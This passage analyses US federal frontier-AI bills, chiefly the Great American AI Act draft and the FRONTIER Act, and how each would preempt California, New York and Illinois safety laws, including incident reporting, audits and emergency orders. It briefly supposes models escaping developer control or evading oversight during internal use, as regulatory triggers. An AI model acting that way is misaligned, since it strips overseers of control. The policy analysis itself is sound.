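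Transparency reports have a better chance of surviving, because a developer must publish one on or before release and the exception covers activities "upon" deployment. The basic facts in a report, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses, resemble a product label. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable, since they describe tests done before release. Even if the duty to publish the summaries survived, it might have little effect without the framework, because a company that no longer had to assess a model could have nothing to summarize.

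Whether a duty to report an incident survives preemption may depend on when the incident happens. If a released model escaped its developer's control and someone died, the duty to report it would fit the exception for events after deployment. An incident during training or internal testing comes before deployment, so the exception might not cover it, although California could argue that reporting an accident is not part of developing a model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved a released model and an unreleased one, so if SB 53 had required a report, the duty might have survived only for the released model.

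The requirement to summarize risk from internal use also looks like regulation of development, because the company has not released the model. But the draft defines "deploy" in two ways. For the federal safety duties, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The preemption section's definition covers making a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software" and does not mention a third party.

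California could therefore argue that a company deploys a model when it lets its own engineers use it, which would bring internal use within the exception. Developers would reply that this reading treats most staff testing as post-deployment activity and leaves the clause little to preempt. The mismatch may have been an oversight, but it could determine whether states can regulate a model that a company uses only internally.

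The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would probably survive for released models, since it regulates what companies tell the public.

A developer might still argue that if the clause preempts one duty in SB 53, it preempts all of SB 53, because it refers to any "law or regulation" on development. That argument would probably fail, because courts usually examine the particular provision in dispute and SB 53 has a severability clause.

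Most provisions of the New York and Illinois laws would be affected in the same way, because they share California's wording. Illinois's outside auditors would lose much of their work if the state could no longer enforce the frameworks they check. New York's ownership register has a better chance of surviving, because it regulates the company rather than what the company does to a model.

### Which other state laws would fall

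According to its sponsors, the draft would affect more than frontier laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". It separately lists California's AB 2013 and part of the state's SB 942 as laws the draft would preempt. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

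AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objects that the law applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would replace SB 942 with voluntary standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

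These examples suggest that the sponsors expected the clause to apply, at least in part, based on a law's practical effect on development. SB 942 concerns what a released product generates, so it looks like regulation of development only if a company has to build the watermark into the model. AB 2013 is a closer case because it concerns training data, but its duty applies to systems "made publicly available to Californians for use", according to Proskauer's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills Touching on Training Data*.

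Courts wouldn't have to follow a document from one member's office, but AI companies would cite it. If AB 2013 were preempted even though it applies only to released systems, California would have difficulty defending SB 53's requirement to include risk summaries in transparency reports.

Bullock reports that a few commentators expect the clause to preempt only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them. He disagrees, and thinks it would almost certainly preempt several others as well:

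- parts of Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material
- California's AB 2013
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a stricter law on algorithmic bias
- some California privacy regulations on automated decisions.

Bullock is right that the clause would extend beyond frontier laws, because its text covers "any" AI model. Texas's ban, for example, expressly covers developing a system, so it would probably be preempted under either test. Trahan's office maintains that the draft would preserve laws on child sexual abuse material as laws of general applicability. That would protect an ordinary criminal law against possessing such material, but probably not a ban written specifically for AI developers.

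It is less certain whether the draft would preempt child-safety laws for chatbots. Bullock thinks the clause might preempt laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws regulate companies that operate chatbots, but the companies could realistically comply only through training or fine-tuning. The Future of Privacy Forum also sees a risk that the clause would preempt chatbot laws that require changes to a model before release. DLA Piper, however, expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected.

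DLA Piper's view is more plausible for rules that a company can meet without changing the model, by checking users' ages, showing a warning or screening replies with a separate filter. Bullock's concern would be stronger if a state required the model itself to refuse certain requests, because the company might have to retrain it.

Others objected to any division between development and deployment. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that all core safety work happens during development. An employer that buys a biased hiring system, for instance, usually can't retrain the underlying model. If states can regulate only the employer, they will put the duty on the company less able to fix the problem.

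The claim about safety work is too strong, since Anthropic dealt with the weakness in Fable 5 after release by adding a separate classifier. But some protections have to come before release. For example, once a company has published a model's weights, it can't force users to install a safer version.

### What would replace the state laws

In return, the draft offered a fuller set of duties at the federal level than any of the three states has enacted. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these documents. Every six months, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI would check each large developer's compliance and judge whether its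 precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to a developer whose precautions fell short. Violations of the draft's reporting and audit duties could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue. The draft would also add whistleblower protections. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current funding is $15 million according to Trahan's office.

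Some of these duties would start only after the state laws had stopped applying. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports.

If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, California could no longer have enforced its framework duty from that day, but developers would not have had to publish a federal framework until 1 January 2028. The main federal duties and the preemption clause would both have expired on 1 January 2030, so the federal framework duty would have applied for only two of the three years of preemption.

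### The three-year sunset

Trahan's office presents the sunset as a way to keep Congress involved, because legislators would have to look at court rulings and changes in technology before renewing the preemption. The sunset would also limit the damage if the federal rules turn out badly.

The clause would restrict states in more ways than the 2025 moratorium, which only barred them from enforcing AI laws. "Establish" would stop them from making new laws on model development, and "continue in effect" makes clear that existing ones, including SB 53, would lose their force too.

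The phrase "continue in effect" would not repeal SB 53, however. Congress has used it in other preemption clauses, including one on medical devices. State laws generally become enforceable again when preemption ends, so California should be able to enforce SB 53 again once the clause expires, though it probably could not penalize a developer for ignoring the law during the three years of preemption.

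Reviving the laws would be less simple in practice. In the example above, the New York and Illinois laws would be preempted on the day they were due to take effect, and most of their duties would first apply in 2030. By then, state offices might have lost the staff they had hired to enforce the laws. The laws would also return with their 2026 computing threshold and definitions, however much AI had changed.

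Revival is also not guaranteed. The preemption clause and the federal duties have separate sunset provisions, so Congress could renew the clause while letting the duties lapse. A company that wanted that result would need Congress to pass a new bill.

Bullock thinks losing the laws that states have not yet passed would matter far more than losing the existing ones. He argues that the three frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and that states would pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. Federal rules would at least partly replace the existing laws, but not a future state requirement that Congress had never considered.

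The recent record supports him. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws within about nine months, so three years is a long time for states to stop legislating. The clause would probably have blocked OpenAI's proposal that California make developers monitor models in training for serious incidents, because that would regulate development directly. Michigan's bill on outside audits would have faced the same obstacle.

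Under the clause, states could still have passed laws on deployment. It would have blocked bad state laws on development along with good ones, which is much of its appeal to supporters. But Congress itself would have had to notice any new risk from model development and act on it.

### Reactions on release

Four members of the House, two from each party, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft on 4 June 2026. One of them, Republican Erin Houchin of Indiana, said it would create a national standard for developing models while letting states protect children (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was more cautious and called it "an encouraging first step".

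House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours, saying in a *STATEMENT* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this was unfair to the draft, which he considers the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still opposed passing it as written because he thought its preemption was too broad.

Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption, not to the federal duties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week pressing Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control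 but said it did too little to justify preemption.

In a 16 June letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers warned that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" at a time of rapid technological change. That description of "continue in effect" is fair if courts adopt the functional test, but exaggerated if they read the clause narrowly.

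Industry objected to different parts of the draft. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but criticized what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that developers would have to hand over trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) judged the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, despite opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

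That summer, the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill on audits and transparency, the FRONTIER Act, rather than advancing the whole draft as one bill, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

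## The FRONTIER Act: from a ceiling on state rules to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after they released the Great American AI Act draft. The draft would have barred state laws on model development in general. The new bill would bar state duties only on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would let states keep stronger standards, which would turn the federal standard from a ceiling into a floor.

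### What the July clause covers

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- **Transparency:** telling a state or the public how the developer manages catastrophic risk, what its tests for such risk found, or what a model can do, where that bears on the risk.
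- **Auditing:** having anyone other than the developer assess how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows rules on the subject. This area includes any requirement to obtain a certificate, registration or other approval in connection with training or releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting:** telling a government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

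The savings clause preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting minors, and state rules on AI that the state buys or uses. It also preserves laws on how companies and individuals use AI systems, as long as those laws impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release.

Several laws that the June draft threatened would not be preempted. California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and the state's watermarking law do not address catastrophic risk. Texas's ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule.

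The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* describes the July preemption as covering only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. That is accurate for transparency and auditing, but the preemption of incident reporting is wider. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring that the model be a frontier model or the danger catastrophic. Suppose a state required developers of medical chatbots to report cases in which a model recommended a lethal dose of a drug to an adult. A developer could argue that section 9 bars that rule, even though no federal duty would replace it. The state's best reply would be that the heading refers to "frontier AI" incident reporting.

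All three areas concern information about safety. Section 9 does not mention state rules on what a developer may build or release, so a state might still be able to ban the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as in New York's original RAISE Act. It might also be able to require a shutdown capability, or let courts block dangerous AI programs, as Anthropic recommended to California. The June draft would probably have stopped a state from enacting the deployment ban or the shutdown requirement.

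A state that tried this would face a lawsuit. Developers could argue that a state release ban obstructs the federal procedure for suspending dangerous models. The savings clause would not rule out that argument, because the clause limits only section 9. The state also could not require developers to prove a model's safety to an outside assessor before release. But as worded, the preemption clause displaces the states' milder duties while leaving room for much stricter ones, a result the sponsors may not have intended.

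### Whether existing state laws would fall

The bill never defines "new". Lori Trahan's office says section 9 is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* also says the bill would displace all three, but the wording of the clause is less clear.

California could argue that an obligation is new only if a state creates it after the federal act becomes law. SB 53 has bound developers since January 2026, so on this reading it would survive, and the clause would stop only later amendments to it and later laws in other states. The word "enforce" would still have a purpose, because a state might pass a law despite the ban and then try to apply it.

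A developer would reply that a state requirement is "new" if it adds to what federal law requires, however old the state law is. On that reading, California could enforce duties that match the federal ones, as the Supreme Court lets states do for medical devices, but not duties that go further.

The drafting gives some support to each side. Legislators who want to spare existing laws often set a cut-off date, as California did when SB 53 preempted local rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025. Section 9 has no such date. But the June draft barred states from letting laws on model development "continue in effect", and the July bill omits those words. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that courts should read an express preemption clause by its plain wording, without a presumption in the states' favor. Even read that way, Section 9 includes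 the word "new", which suggests that it spares existing laws.

The bill's purpose supports the developers' position. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and leaving all three state laws untouched would not create a uniform standard. The act would therefore probably preempt existing laws, at least where they require more than it does. The text does not guarantee that result, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or adding a date.

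The status of Illinois's audit duty would be unclear even if a court chose the reading that favors states. The legislature enacted the duty in 2026, but it does not apply until January 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, one side could plausibly argue that the duty predated the federal law because it had already been enacted, and the other that it did not because it did not yet apply to anyone.

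### No sunset and no delayed start

Section 9 of the July bill has no sunset, so it would restrict state laws until Congress changed it. It would cover a narrower range of laws than the June draft, whose restrictions would have lasted three years. The federal duties would not expire either, which removes a risk in the June draft that Congress might renew the preemption but let the duties lapse.

The clause also has no delayed start, although most of the federal duties do. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2027, it would have taken effect in this order:

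- 1 January 2027: the preemption and the federal duty to publish transparency reports begin.
- 30 June 2027: the deadline for the Commerce Department to open a channel for incident reports and to set minimum requirements for frameworks.
- 1 January 2028: the deadline for large developers to publish frameworks, hire compliance auditors and register.
- One year after the department licenses the first independent verification organization (IVO) with capacity to take on work: the deadline for the biggest developers to hire one.

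During the first six months, a developer might have nowhere to send a federal incident report, and states could no longer require incident reports. The developer would still have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. One sentence in section 9 could do that by tying the end of each state duty to the start of its federal counterpart.

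### Federal and state duties compared

The bill creates three tiers of frontier developers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The table compares the July text with the state laws it would displace.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act as introduced | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Annual revenue above $500 million |
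| Very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | No such tier |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish and follow one that meets federal minimum requirements | Large developers publish and follow one, mostly on their own terms |
| Compliance audit | Every year for large developers | Every year in Illinois from 2028; none in California or New York |
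| Independent verification | A licensed IVO reports on each very large developer at least every six months | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to law enforcement | 24 hours |
| Emergency orders | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation for each day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
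| State attorneys general | Those who opt in receive reports and can sue under the federal act | Each enforces its own state's law |

The federal duties are heavier on most points. The daily penalties would end the uncertainty in SB 53 about whether a long breach counts as one violation or many. A large developer that went 30 days without a required framework could face $30 million in federal penalties, while California might be able to seek only $1 million. The federal penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's civil penalties do not cover.

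State laws require more in a few places. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The federal list requires developers to describe how they decide whether to use a model internally, but it has no separate item on managing the risk from that use. The federal ban on false statements covers only knowing misstatements in a transparency report, so a false claim in a developer's framework would not violate it.

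The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal rules to those models. States might be able to act sooner. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a state transparency rule for a model below the threshold would seem to fall outside section 9.

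#### Independent verification

IVOs are the bill's largest addition to state law. As in the June draft, they would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which Illinois does not require auditors to do. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

After an IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, or list refusal as a violation. The published report would put some pressure on the developer, although the developer could redact trade secrets and other sensitive information. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

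Licensed IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, including suits under state law. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is in section 5, separate from the clause on state laws, but it also preempts state law. It might encourage firms to become IVOs, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

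#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

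The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground. It would probably have changed how the government handled Fable 5 in June. The Commerce Secretary would have had to explain the order to Anthropic and send a copy to congressional committees within three days. But courts could not have reviewed a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. The Fable order ended after 18 days, so it could have begun and ended without ordinary judicial review. Officials could also avoid the procedure by citing a different danger and using export law.

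#### State attorneys general

State attorneys general could no longer enforce their states' frontier AI laws, but they could help enforce the federal one. Those who opted in could see incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and could sue for penalties and injunctions. SB 53, by contrast, lets California's attorney general seek only civil penalties.

The states would have a subordinate role, however. If the US attorney general sued a developer first, a state could not sue over the same violations until the federal case ended. If the state sued first, a later federal case would pause the state's. A slow federal case could therefore delay a state's for years.

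The right to opt in also depends on federal regulations that the bill permits but does not require. An administration that disliked state enforcement could decline to write them, and developers could then argue that no attorney general had validly opted in.

### Two companies that the laws classify differently

Suppose Company A and Company B have each trained a frontier model. Company A had $300 million in revenue last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. Company B had $600 million in revenue and has spent $800 million on AI development over the same periods.

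Company A counts as large under the federal bill because it meets both tests. It would need a framework and an annual audit, and would have to register. It does not count as large in California, where it only has to publish basic facts about new models and report incidents. The federal spending test partly restores the one New York's sponsors gave up in negotiations with Hochul.

Company B counts as large under California's SB 53 but not under the federal bill, because its spending is $200 million below the federal threshold. If section 9 displaced SB 53, Company B would have no framework duty under either law. Section 9 protects every company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even if it has no federal framework duty. Company B would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents to the Commerce Department.

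The result for Company B depends on the period over which its money is counted. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, while the federal bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and updates the total every month. If Company B spent $800 million each year, it would pass the $1 billion threshold in its second year and be large under both laws.

Both laws also count affiliates, which could change whether a company counts as large. California's definition includes parent companies. The federal definition refers to entities that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. If Company B's direct parent had spent another $500 million on AI, including the parent would bring the total to $1.3 billion and make Company B large. The omission looks like a drafting mistake that a court might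 correct, but a company close to the threshold would have a reason to test the literal reading.

### One theft under each reporting rule

On Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer confirms that intruders have copied the weights of one of its frontier models. Nobody has been hurt. On 20 April it learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that patients died. If the three state laws and the federal reporting duty all applied, the ordinary deadlines would be these:

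| Law | Report due after the theft | Report due after the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | 4 March | None for the same theft, though the developer could amend its first report |
| California SB 53 | None | 5 May |
| New York RAISE Act | None | 23 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | 23 April |

The state deadlines don't start until April because the state laws count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company might dispute whether deaths from a later cyberattack "result" from the theft. The federal bill has no injury requirement for stolen weights, so the government would learn of the theft almost seven weeks before the first state deadline began to run. If more deaths were imminent in April, the 24-hour deadlines would apply instead.

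The federal definition of loss of control does not require an injury either, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified for a report under the federal bill. California decided that it did not qualify under state law. Representative Erin Houchin cited the break-in when she and her colleagues introduced the bill.

For thefts of weights, then, a federal ceiling would replace weak state rules with a better one, but the states would still lose something. The federal report would go to the Commerce Department and to attorneys general who had opted in, and the bill gives California's Office of Emergency Services no right to receive it. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would also have had six months to open its reporting channel, so the channel might not have existed at the time of the 1 March theft.

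### Why the July bill won more support

The narrower clause changed several critics' minds. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft over its broad preemption, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and expected it to be hard to pass. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft on similar grounds but endorsed the July bill.

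These reactions are not a representative sample, because Trahan's office collected them, along with praise from AVERI and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. Even in that collection, some supporters had reservations. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill a step in the right direction but said important issues remained.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had led the opposition to the draft, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

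Some of the sponsors also wanted changes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" when he cosponsored it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August he pushed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. The July text requires developers to report a loss of control but sets no specific rule for preventing one.

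### The November turn to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep standards stronger than the federal ones. For example, California could still require a framework from Company B, or add the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August.

The revisions removed one of the main arguments for the bill. In July, Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". A floor would give them one set of minimum duties, but they would still have to check what each state added.

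It is unclear whether Obernolte accepts the change. In July he said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and his office presented uniformity as one of the bill's purposes. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Their agreement matters because a sponsor cannot rewrite an introduced bill alone, and a committee or the full House has to adopt the new language. H.R. 9925 as introduced still contains the ceiling.

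The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

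Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would bring in outside reviewers and leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support shows that at least one Republican supports a floor, but it is not evidence that the party's leaders would accept that approach. The Senate talks that stalled in September were about a bill that would override state laws.

The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, and Beyer said the sponsors were seeking advice on the legislative text. Until they publish that text, nobody can check whether its preemption language matches their description.

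### Deciding which rule is stronger

New York's 72-hour deadline shows why the wording of a floor matters. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident to the federal government, so New York's deadline would plainly have been stronger. The July bill shortened the federal deadline to 72 hours, the same as New York's.

If a floor protected only state standards stronger than the federal one, a developer could argue that New York's equal deadline was no longer protected. The argument would be stronger against California's 15-day deadline, which is weaker than the federal one. If the floor protected every state rule that a company could obey alongside the federal one, both deadlines would survive. The developer would send the same report to the federal government, New York and California within 72 hours. If the federal rule met SB 53's conditions, California could designate it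 under that law so that the developer would not have to file a duplicate report with the state.

The federal and New York reporting rules differ in more than their deadlines. The federal bill covers stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, but New York's law does not. New York's regulators can add reporting requirements. The state's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the federal penalty is $1 million but can grow every day. A court comparing the rules part by part might keep New York's power to add requirements but discard its definition of an incident. If the court instead compared the rules as a whole, it would have to decide how many days of federal penalties outweigh the higher state maximum.

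Audit rules are even harder to compare, because Illinois would audit Company B but not Company A, and the federal bill would do the opposite. Neither rule is stronger overall, so the only way to keep both protections is to apply both rules.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally overrides contrary state rules, except those that are "more stringent". Federal regulations define that term separately for different subjects. For example, a state rule on disclosing records is more stringent if it permits fewer disclosures, while a rule on patients' access to their own records is more stringent if it gives them more access. Similar definitions for frontier AI could count a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident or an audit of more companies as more stringent.

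The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, lets a federal agency determine whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. That approach would be quicker than years of lawsuits, but the survival of state laws would depend on whoever ran the agency. Under the July bill, that would probably be the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. An official in an administration that has ordered its agencies to challenge state AI laws might decide that very few of those laws are stronger than the federal one.

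Congress could avoid most of these disputes by leaving out the comparison and displacing a state rule only when a company could not obey both that rule and the federal one. All three state laws would then survive almost intact, since they mostly require companies to publish or report information that federal law does not forbid them to disclose. Developers would have to meet duplicate requirements, and states could keep adding duties, which the July clause was meant to stop.

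## Proposals to trade preemption for a federal frontier standard

A federal floor would leave state laws in force, so it gives supporters of preemption little reason to vote for new federal duties. The alternative is a trade in which states give up their frontier rules and Congress enacts duties at least as strong.

Proposals to trade preemption for a federal standard became common because preemption with nothing in return kept failing. The Center for American Progress noted in November 2025 that a new attempt outside a budget bill would need 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from both parties. The next month, Republicans gave up on adding to the annual defense bill the block on state AI laws that President Trump had demanded. Even Senate Republican leader John Thune called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

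### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

OpenAI proposed an early version of this trade in March 2025, in comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal testing body would have received relief from state rules. They would have given up very little, since they could have stopped cooperating at any time.

OpenAI offered more on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. Federal duties copied from state laws would start out about as strong as the originals. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", as quoted by Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. That suggests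 OpenAI would rather have an imperfect federal law than none.

Anthropic has set stricter terms. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) listed the conditions on which it would accept preemption:

- Congress must enact a regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.
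- Preemption must cover only the functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting.
- Courts must resolve ambiguity in the states' favor and must not infer that Congress has occupied the rest of the field.
- Complying with the federal rules must not give a company immunity, or a presumption against liability, under state law.

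The first condition compares a federal law with Anthropic's proposals rather than with the state laws it would displace. The proposals are tougher than the state laws in most respects. They would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if the developer also met a revenue or spending test. Developers would publish risk reports every six months, and outside evaluators would see the unredacted versions and publish their own reviews. Companies would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. But they would have 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal law could therefore meet the first condition and still replace those states' deadline with a longer one.

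### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would preempt some state laws on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In return, developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, report incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers.

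The draft would also make it hard for the government to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other department or official could suspend a model. Anthropic had a direct interest in that limit because it had lost Fable 5 to a government order in June.

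Safety advocates objected to the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or federal standards, and the government would find it much harder to block a model. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

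Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework. That is fair for the court procedure, which the framework lists as one option, but much less so for the evaluators. The framework warns against "evaluator shopping", suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and recommends exploring a licensing system. If these measures count among the framework's "strongest measures", the bill would not justify preemption on Anthropic's own published terms.

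The company told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. More precise wording would not address the complaints about evaluators and blocking powers.

### Safety groups and policy writers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigned against the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, but its response to their July bill was more specific. Its president, Brad Carson, objected that the market for private auditors would take years to develop while preemption would start immediately, and that the bill's loose drafting could preempt laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI also objected to the lack of a sunset clause, and to letting developers judge for themselves whether the benefits of a high-risk model justify releasing it. Congress could fix all of these problems and still bar states from setting stricter rules, but ARI has not promised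 to support such a bill.

Encode has judged each proposal by the federal duties it would create. In July, Calvin gave a qualified welcome to the FRONTIER Act, which at the time would have barred states from setting stricter rules. Three months later, he condemned Anthropic's draft, which would preempt state laws on the same three subjects.

Scott Wiener has said SB 53, which he wrote, would make a good national standard. But in February 2026 he called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that the audits he had dropped from his earlier bill could return under California's next governor, though a federal ceiling might prevent that.

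Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed in 2025 that Congress pair preemption with a transparency requirement for the largest developers. Anton Leicht argues that the federal government should build up its capacity to regulate. Bullock draws on that argument to support, with qualifications, trading preemption for a federal standard.

| Who | Ceiling or floor | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
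| OpenAI | Ceiling in its 2025 proposal | At first only voluntary federal testing; since June 2026, federal duties based on state laws |
| Dean Ball | Ceiling | A federal transparency duty for the largest developers |
| Anthropic | Narrow ceiling | Federal rules as strong as its June framework, with state liability law left intact |
| Bullock | Narrow ceiling | A robust federal duty for each kind of state duty that Congress displaces |
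| Encode | Open to a ceiling | Stronger federal duties than in Anthropic's draft |
| ARI | No commitment to a ceiling | Objects to immediate, loosely drafted or permanent preemption |
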